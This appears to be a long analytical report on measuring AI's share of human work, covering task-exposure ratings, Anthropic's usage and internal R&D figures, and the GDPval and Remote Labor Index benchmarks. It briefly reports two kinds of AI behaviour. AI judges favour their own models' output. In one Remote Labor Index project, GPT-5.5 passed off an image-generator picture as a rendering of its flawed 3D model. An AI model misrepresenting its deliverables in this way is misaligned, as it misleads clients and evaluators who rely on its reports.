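At first he required AI programs to do the jobs, but later he required only a demonstration that they could. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. If nobody wants a product, no machine will take over the job of making it, but we can still ask whether a machine could. Actual automation also depends on factors that have little to do with AI, and the labour-law blog OnLabor lists economics, regulation and culture. For example, a higher minimum wage might lead more firms to buy machines, which would raise the count of automated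 jobs even if no AI system had improved.

Nilsson wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the jobs, although someone could in principle build 1,500 special-purpose systems, one for each job. An educable system would start with extensive built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and would pick up the rest through instruction. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, made this the goal of their road map. They contrast such a system with Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Moving Watson into insurance or call-centre work would have required a lot of reprogramming, which they compare to doing brain surgery on a person for each new kind of task.

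In *What is AGI?*, written for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser suggested a way to run the employment test. Researchers would agree on a list of economically important jobs, write a vocational exam for each and give the machine all of them. The exam for truck drivers could be the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence. Muehlhauser thought the test was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But he argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly any one of them after a lifetime of training for it, and that a general AI that has near-perfect memory and never sleeps should be able to train for them all.

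A person would score very low on this test. Someone who could pass three exams out of 1,500 without further training would score 0.2%, yet everyone agrees that people are generally intelligent. People are general mostly because they can be taught other jobs, and that ability needs its own test.

As with the bar exam, a pass on a test designed for people can mislead when the candidate is a machine. Davis, a computer scientist, made this point in a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A truck-driving examiner, for example, doesn't check whether the candidate would stop if the trailer caught fire.

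### From jobs to tasks

Nobody has written all those exams. Researchers have mostly asked people to judge what machines could do, and the answers depend heavily on whether the question is about jobs or tasks.

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and other researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that this method assumes machines take over whole occupations, when they usually take over particular tasks. They used data on what individual workers do and estimated that, on average across 21 countries, about 9% of jobs were at high risk. The technology was much the same in both studies, so most of the difference came from the method of counting.

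Most current counts start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each of roughly 800 occupations. A single task can combine several activities. For example, one task for supervisors of security workers is "Recruit, interview, and hire security personnel", according to Singulariki, a private site that displays O*NET data. An AI system might write the advertisement and sort the applications in minutes but be no use in the interview, so a rater has to decide whether that counts as doing the task.

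The raters may be experts, ordinary people or language models. Some judge whether existing technology could automate a task completely, others whether it would save a worker a lot of time. For the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, computer scientists rated how well AI would do on the 13 tasks in nine practical tests of occupational skills. This is close to Muehlhauser's idea, except that the experts predicted the results instead of having machines take the tests.

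Experts who rated AI on the same literacy and numeracy tests disagreed because they weren't sure how general the system was supposed to be, according to Staneva, who wrote about the project for the OECD. A program built for one reading test might pass it easily, but that wouldn't show that it could read an insurance policy.

### Exposure, ability, use and replacement

Headlines about the percentage of jobs AI can do may be using any of four different numbers. The O*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" shows how they differ. Raters marked it as fully exposed to AI, meaning a language model could greatly speed it up. It would be fairly easy to test whether a model makes good refill decisions. But Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had never observed Claude doing this task in its usage data. Even if doctors did start using Claude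 for refills, they would still have the rest of their work to do.

Exposure is the easiest of the four to estimate. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate O*NET tasks. A task gets a 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic's March 2026 report, *Labor market impacts of AI*, still used these ratings. Based on these ratings, 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are feasible for a language model.

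A task can get the top rating even if a person still has to spend half the original time on it, so AI couldn't necessarily do 94% of a programmer's work. The ratings also date from 2023, so they can't measure progress since then unless someone rates the tasks again.

Testing what AI can do is more convincing but much more expensive. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

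Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, and nobody has tested AI on a representative sample of all paid work. In GDPval, experts compare AI's work with that of professionals. The Remote Labor Index consists of whole freelance projects. Both include more occupations than Epoch's tasks, but only work done on a computer.

Figures on how people use AI for job tasks come mainly from AI companies. For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses software to match conversations with O*NET tasks while keeping their content private. The fifth report drew on a million conversations from February 2026, The Decoder reported. By then, according to Anthropic, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs, up from 36% in the first report, from early 2025.

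The 49% is a share of jobs, not of work. A job counts even if people have never brought the other three quarters of its tasks to Claude, and most people in that job may never have used it. People also often do part of the task themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. On the other hand, the index leaves out everything people do with other companies' models.

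Anthropic's March report also has a stricter measure, "observed exposure", which gives more weight to automated use. In computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure was 33%, compared with the 94% that raters had thought feasible. The 61-point gap may include tasks that Claude can't do, tasks that nobody has asked it to do, and tasks that the law reserves for a person, but the usage data don't show how much each contributes.

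Researchers can also ask workers directly. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. The answers were higher than observed exposure and lower than the theoretical ratings. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year, perhaps because they knew more about the judgment the job requires. The sample isn't representative of workers in general. About 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and few did physical work.

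There is no good count of the jobs AI has replaced. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic compared occupations in early 2026, it found no rise in unemployment in those most exposed to AI, but some early warning signs for young workers. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts announced in the United States in 2025. But employers choose which reasons to give, and investors would probably rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that it hired too many people. The count also misses companies that quietly stop hiring.

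### Three calculations

Even if everyone agreed on exactly which tasks AI can do, they could still report very different percentages. Imagine a small company whose weekly work looks like this:

| Work | Tasks on the list | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 6 | 40 | $60 | yes |
| Bookkeeping | 6 | 20 | $30 | yes |
| Meeting clients | 4 | 40 | $50 | no |
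| Cleaning and deliveries | 4 | 100 | $18 | no |

AI can do 12 of the 20 tasks (60%). Those tasks take 60 of the 200 hours (30%) and account for $3,000 of the $6,800 in wages (44%). An investor might care most about the share of wages, and a union about the share of hours. The 60% depends partly on how finely someone divided the work. Splitting bookkeeping into 12 smaller tasks would raise it to 69% without changing anything at the company.

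These percentages don't describe the work that is left. Anthropic looked at what would remain of some occupations without the tasks it has observed Claude doing. Travel agents' work would require less skill, because they would lose complicated planning and keep routine tasks such as collecting payments. Property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts, so their work would require more skill.

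Another problem is that tasks depend on each other. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks in a row, and an AI system does each one correctly 95% of the time. A rater might reasonably mark all ten as covered. But if one mistake ruins the result and the mistakes are independent, the system's chance of completing the job is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To complete it 95% of the time, the system would need to do each task correctly about 99.5% of the time.

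Mistakes may not be independent. If the system always fails on the same difficult cases, the chance of finishing could be as high as 95%, and if the mistakes never overlap, it could be as low as 50%. If mistakes are independent, a reviewer who catches and fixes half of them after each step would raise the chance from 60% to about 78%, though the company would have to pay the reviewer.

The time people still spend on a job also limits how much faster it can go. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the whole job goes five times faster. If AI needs a tenth of the original time for its share, the job goes only about 3.6 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about running programs on several processors at once.

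So equal gains in coverage can have very unequal effects. Going from 0% to 50% can at most double the speed of the work, while going from 90% to 95% can also double it, from ten times the original speed to twenty. These are upper limits, and the remaining human work may grow when AI produces more for people to check. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

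### How much of its own research Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the count as a way for the public to see how much AI is building the next version of itself.

The method resembles an O*NET study of a single company. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents dated July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation.

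The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level request while a person only supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

That last figure makes the jump from under 1% to 26% less surprising. If many tasks were just below the threshold in February, a fairly modest improvement in Claude's abilities could have moved a lot of them over it.

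Claude also rated its own work, and language models acting as judges tend to favour their own output. A similar bias could have raised the 26% figure, although Claude was judging who led each task rather than how good the result was. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, which should help.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some outside evidence on a related question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over 11 weeks, a small team looked at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.1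 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Amdahl's law shows why the 26% can't be converted into a speedup. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with anything else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is higher, which could easily be because Claude also helps with most of the other 74%. (The two numbers also measure different things. Models could improve faster because researchers had better ideas, without anyone working faster.)

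Counting code would give a larger estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming the newer code is as good and as concise as the old, he concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

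AI research is probably easier to automate than most work, because nearly all of it happens on computers and the people doing it are experts at getting AI to work. The 26% figure at Anthropic is decent evidence that Claude can run substantial parts of a difficult profession under supervision, but it is a bad basis for guessing how much of a nurse's work Claude could lead.

### From coverage to generality

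A high count is good evidence that AI is economically useful but weaker evidence that it is general, because a large collection of narrow tools could also get a high count. Muehlhauser imagined a "Kludge AI" that combined many of the best narrow programs and was superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. If engineers kept adding programs, it could eventually do most of the jobs on a list and still be unable to do a newly invented one.

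This objection was more serious in 2012 than it is now. Engineers would have had to rebuild much of Watson to use it in a new industry, whereas the same Claude model can write software, plan a trip and do bookkeeping. But developers train their models on many kinds of professional work, so some of this range may come from practice on particular tasks.

Testers could reduce the problem by requiring one system to do all the jobs and by choosing some of them at random after its training ends. The system would get the same manuals and instruction as a new employee. This test would be closer to what Nilsson asked for than a count of exposed tasks, but it would take far longer.

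The list of jobs also changes. Agriculture employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, but most people still had jobs, many of them in occupations that hadn't existed before.

Suppose a list has 100 tasks and AI can do 60. People then stop doing those 60 and take up 60 new ones, of which AI can do 15. AI can still do 60% of the old list, so it hasn't become worse, but it can do only 15% of the new list because it can't do any of the 40 tasks that people kept. The score on a list that researchers keep updating may never reach 100%, while the score on a fixed list may reach it long before machines can do everything people do. Looking at the new tasks separately would be more informative. If AI could do most of them as soon as they appeared, without special training, that would be quite strong evidence of generality.

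Finally, testers have to decide whether to count physical work. At least eight of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's slide are mainly physical, including farm worker, small engine repairer and hand packer. An AI system that could do only the other 14, but do them perfectly, would score 64% if all the jobs count and 100% if only the mental ones do. Morris and colleagues don't think general AI needs a body, so they would presumably prefer the second score, but an employer who needs physical work done would find the first more useful.

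Including physical jobs also means counting machines that nobody considers intelligent. A restaurant's dishwashing machine does a large part of a human dishwasher's job by spraying hot water at plates on a rack. Davis notes that new technology often transforms a process in this way instead of copying what people did. The machine counts as a partial success on Nilsson's test, but it has nothing to do with general AI.

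## GDPval: expert judges compare AI work with professionals' work

A rater who marks a task as feasible for AI is making a prediction, and checking it requires giving the task to an AI system and judging the result. OpenAI did this on a fairly large scale for GDPval, a benchmark it released in September 2025 and named after gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output. A professional writes a task based on their own work and completes it, an AI system does the same task, and other professionals decide which result is better.

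### How OpenAI built the tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mostly on a computer. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on the important and frequent ones. This produced 44 occupations, five from each of eight sectors and four from retail, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The list includes lawyers, software developers and film editors, but also nurses, pharmacists and concierges, who do a lot of their work away from a computer.

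OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years' experience in these occupations (the average was 14) and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each wrote requests, supplied any files a colleague would need, and produced the finished work (the "deliverable"). Every task went through at least three reviews, including one by someone in the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could do it from the information given. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, and the paper's scores come from those.

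In an example from Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, the AI system acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. It must write a PDF manual explaining to the other concierges how to book lodgings for new and prospective members. It gets two Word files, one with the steps and one with screenshots. Other tasks call for spreadsheets, slides, engineering drawings or video, and about two thirds come with at least one file. The professionals estimate that half of the tasks in the full set take a person no more than 4 hours, but that the longest takes 605 hours.

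### Wins, ties and parity

In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), a judge from the relevant occupation gets the request, the files and two unlabeled deliverables, one from a model and one from the person who wrote the task. The judge decides whether the model's work is better than, as good as or worse than the person's. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three people judge each result, so each score rests on about 1,980 judgments. The judges could sometimes guess which deliverable was the model's. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

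The usual headline figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge rates the model's work as better than or as good as the professional's. Counting ties this way can change which model looks best. Suppose judges compare two models with professionals 100 times each:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | Win-or-tie rate | Ties count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 50% | 47.5% |
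| Model B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Model A is 15 points ahead on wins alone, while Model B is 20 points ahead on wins or ties. OpenAI publishes the wins-or-ties figure in its launch announcements. Epoch AI charts wins alone by default, so the same model can have quite different GDPval scores on the two websites.

Patwardhan and colleagues treat a win-or-tie rate of 50% as parity, the point at which a model's work is about as good as the professionals'. This is slightly generous to the models, because a model at exactly 50% has lost half its comparisons and, if there were any ties, won fewer than half. Model B wins exactly as often as it loses, so it is level with the professionals, and its win-or-tie rate is 70%.

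A score of 50% means parity with the professionals OpenAI recruited, on the tasks those professionals wrote. It doesn't mean that AI can do half of all work, or even half the work of these 44 occupations. The 220 public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14%. A model that always beat the accountants and always lost to the lawyers might also get the same score as one with an even chance of winning in every occupation, but only the first model's results would show an employer which jobs to give it.

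### Scores since 2025

OpenAI tested seven models in the first round, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. OpenAI's paper gives win rates of 39% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, which was about a year older. The 2026 poster put the best model at roughly 74%. By April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

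OpenAI then stopped including this percentage in its main launch tables. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead has a score from GDPval-AA, a version of the test that uses AI judges. When people argued in September 2026 about whether GPT-6 Astra was general AI, the table of professional benchmarks in *GPT-6 Astra* had neither score.

The newer scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It built GDPval-AA from the 220 public tasks. AI judges compare pairs of deliverables, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. At first Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a rotating panel of leading models and set the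 rating of human work at 1000.

| Model | Score | Who published it | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% wins or ties | OpenAI, September 2025 | professionals |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% wins or ties | OpenAI, April 2026 | not given in the launch table |
| GPT-5.5 | 1531 Elo | Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | AI panel |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 Elo | Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | AI panel |
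| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 Elo | Artificial Analysis, version 2.1 | AI models |

The last rating comes from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*. Under the standard Elo formula, a player *d* points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a tie counting as half a win. An 866-point lead over human work would mean an expected score of more than 99%.

That is probably too high, judging by a rough check with GPT-5.5. Its June rating implies a score of about 95% against professionals, but OpenAI published a score of 84.9%, even with every tie counted as a win. The AI judges may rate AI work higher than human judges do. The two tests also ran the model in different software, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Ratings from different months aren't directly comparable either, because Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale in September.

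GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the judges should prefer Sol's work around 56% of the time. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and it beat Sol on several other tests of professional work. I think Astra put less effort into each task, but we can't separate effort from ability using a benchmark score.

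Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GDPval-AA as an additional test outside the company's main index, where it had the largest weight in June.

### The automated grader

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. To measure how well it agreed with people, Patwardhan and colleagues gave full credit when two verdicts matched, half credit when only one was a tie, and none when they were opposite. On this scale, agreement between the grader and the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% among the experts themselves.

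Two judges who chose "better" or "worse" by flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. Because of the five-point gap, the grader's agreement above that baseline is only about three quarters of a human expert's. The grader agreed less with people on work from OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. OpenAI released it as an experimental tool and still recommends human judges.

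The 70.8% also means that experts often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Averaging nearly 2,000 verdicts removes most of the random disagreement, but not the effect of any taste the judges share.

### What the tasks leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that a GDPval task is much easier than a job. The model gets one attempt, with no feedback from a client, and the request contains everything the model needs to know. All the work is done on a computer, and no task requires talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on unwritten knowledge. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a lawyer, who may have to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right thing to write.

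To test how much the clear instructions help, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a number in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

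Even on these tasks, the need to check and sometimes redo the AI's work limits how much time it saves. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, who needed 404 minutes on average. But an expert needed 109 minutes to check the result, and had to do the task from scratch if the result wasn't good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the checking time stayed the same, the process would be about 2.3 times as fast with a model that won 85% of the time, and about 3.6 times as fast with one that never lost.

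### Objections and replies

A win rate counts every loss equally, whether the model's report lacked some detail or recommended fraud. When other experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losses, they most often called the work acceptable but worse than the professional's. They called about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so its work was catastrophic on about 1.8% of all tasks, or one in 55. Professionals cost $361 per task on average, so if a catastrophic failure costs more than about $20,000, the expected damage per task exceeds the cost of hiring a professional.

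People make disastrous mistakes too, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't report a similar severity rating for the professionals' work, so the experiment can't show whether 1.8% is unusually bad. A reviewer would also catch some of the errors. But a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer catastrophes. A model that lost only 15% of the time would cause just as many as GPT-5 if 12% of its losses were catastrophic.

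Good formatting may also sway the judges. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45–48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 got 22%. The article suggests that tidy presentation can raise a model's win rate even when the content is no better. OpenAI's own experiment is consistent with this. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when a prompt told it to check its work, and most of the prompt's instructions were about layout.

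One decent reply is that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the others, so they may be harder for the models. Another is that presentation is part of the job, since a client who gets slides with the text cut off has good reason to complain. Still, a judge can see a bad layout in seconds but may need an hour to find a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet, so I expect polish to matter more on this test than it does to a client who has used the work for a month.

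OpenAI also has an interest in the results, since it makes both the test and some of the models. The blogger amaarora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, complained that OpenAI had published only 220 of the 1,320 tasks, had not released its full harness, and had left out models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The harness matters because settings can change the score. Patwardhan and colleagues found that letting GPT-5 reason for longer added up to 6.1 points.

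In OpenAI's defence, its first results ranked a competitor's model first, and it published enough tasks for amaarora to rebuild a harness and for Artificial Analysis to run its own version. But any developer can now train on the published tasks, and OpenAI says it trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether the model's GDPval performance would improve, and it did. A rising score may therefore partly reflect training on this kind of task.

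Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object to GDPval's choice of occupations. They think the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the best models pay for themselves, so they consider it a mistake to pick fields by their share of GDP. Their own benchmark covers areas such as chip design and biology and omits government and real estate. The best model scored 12% when they released it in November 2026. Their objection is reasonable for an investor but weaker for measuring generality, because a general system should be able to both write the concierge's manual and design the chip.

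### If a model won nearly every time

If a model won 98% of its comparisons, with human judges and tasks it had never seen, professionals in 44 quite different occupations would nearly always prefer its first draft to an experienced colleague's. That would be strong evidence that a single system had broad professional skill.

The score would then be saturated. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with the output of increasingly strong models. This would still allow models to be ranked, but the score would no longer compare them with human performance, and that comparison is the reason to use it as a measure of progress toward general AI.

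It is also unclear how well GDPval scores predict what happens at work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of OpenAI's best models faster. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That would explain about 12% of the variation between departments, and with so few departments, it could easily be due to chance.

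A model with a 98% win rate might still be a poor employee, because GDPval only tests whether it can do a task once someone has chosen it, described it fully and collected the files. An accountant also has to notice when a client is asking the wrong question, chase missing receipts, and remember what went wrong two months earlier. Tests that use whole freelance projects include some of these demands, and AI systems score much lower on them.

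## Whole projects and workdays: the Remote Labor Index and similar tests

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark of 240 complete freelance projects, most of them work that clients had already paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). An AI agent, meaning a model that can use software and work through many steps on its own, gets each project's written brief and files. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

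### Buying old projects from freelancers

The researchers recruited 358 freelancers by advertising on Upwork, a website where clients hire them, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers had done an average of 89 jobs on the site. The researchers collected 550 projects this way, discarded more than half, and added a few dozen from other sources. They published only 10 of the final 240 projects to keep the rest out of training data.

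One client wanted five short animations to advertise earbuds. Another wanted three designs for a bathroom and six furniture layouts for the apartment around it, starting from a scanned floor plan and some photos. A third wanted a browser game in which players merge falling objects. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very long projects, the longest of which took 450 hours, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

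The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and includes a lot of video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical jobs such as local photography, open-ended contracts, and anything that required a team or conversations with the client. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as moving a website up in search rankings, and work that judges couldn't view in a browser. They left out most kinds of writing because AI could already do many of those projects.

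These exclusions affect the score in opposite directions. An agent isn't marked down for being bad at tutoring or project management, but it also gets no credit for web copy it could write. The share of Upwork's jobs that AI could do might therefore be higher or lower than the score.

### Would a client accept it?

Three judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and give it one of three ratings: unacceptable or clearly worse, acceptable and as good, or better. The second and third ratings count as successes, and the majority decides. If the freelancer's work has a minor flaw, the agent's may have a similar one. The researchers first tried a checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design.

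Unlike GDPval's judges, these judges know which work the person did, and their training covers common AI mistakes. They are also much quicker, taking 11 minutes on average, and the suggested limit is 20. That was enough in 2025, when most failures were obvious, but Mazeika and colleagues expect judging to take longer as AI work improves.

Judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was likely because almost all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the judging was reliable. They reviewed every result that judges had accepted, and when they rechecked one comparison from each of 50 random projects, they found no AI work that judges had wrongly rejected.

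### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects (six of 240). It mostly succeeded on cheap ones, earning $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Scores then rose quickly, as shown by the mid-2026 update in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and by Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

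| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

(The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.) With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by about 6 points either way, so it can't explain much of the rise.

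More time, bigger budgets and better tools could explain some of the improvement. In 2025 a run cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30, and some agents had only an hour by default. By mid-2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. The Center for AI Safety had also added a critic to the harness. This second agent inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes.

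The update reports no reruns of the 2025 agents under these conditions, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models and how much from better set-ups. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code with a critic, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects.

The November scores come from a developer's launch announcement, and Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, a setting that lets a model reason for longer. Higher effort can raise scores considerably; in *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, GPT-6 Sol passed 30% of tasks at low effort and 45% at maximum. The increase from 15.8% to 41.3% measures the improvement in the model only if Anthropic used the same harness, budget and judging as the Center for AI Safety, but it is probably too large for settings alone to explain.

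A higher automation rate also doesn't translate directly into savings. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, which is how much the total price of the projects falls when the client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one. Autoflation assumes that the client knows in advance which projects AI will complete. A real client would have to try the agent and hire a freelancer whenever it failed. If AI's successes were worth as much as the average project, a 15.8% success rate would save about $100 per project, less than the $150 that Fable 5 was allowed to spend. At 41.3%, the saving would be about $261. Both figures leave out the cost of checking the work.

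### How the projects go wrong

In 2025, many failures were basic. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing pieces in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly audio editing, simple advertisements, reports and interactive charts.

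By mid-2026 some failures were harder to spot. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room and a 3D model. The picture was supposed to show the model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5 did much better at redesigning an engagement ring, but its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, still looked unprofessional. The Center for AI Safety thinks a client would have rejected all three of the Fable 5 examples in its update.

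The fake bathroom picture also shows why the Center for AI Safety still pays human judges. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on older models' work matched that of human judges. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overrated the newest ones. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and AI agents are still bad at using such software.

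The agents' success rate was about the same or slightly higher on projects that take people longer. Agents can finish some programming and digital art projects in minutes when a person would need hours, but they struggle to transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### Replacing the judges with code

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test AI on long professional projects without human judges. More than 250 experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including manufacturing, law and agriculture.

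Code does most of the scoring. If the task is to write instructions for a cutting machine, for example, a program first checks whether the tool would collide with anything, and if it would, the score is zero. Otherwise the program measures how closely the finished surface would match the expert's. For a minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

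This method limits which projects the test can include. The designers would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", because a program has nothing to compare the result with, but would accept a request to reproduce a particular game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. The RLI has the opposite bias, since its human judges can assess an original design but must be able to view it in a browser.

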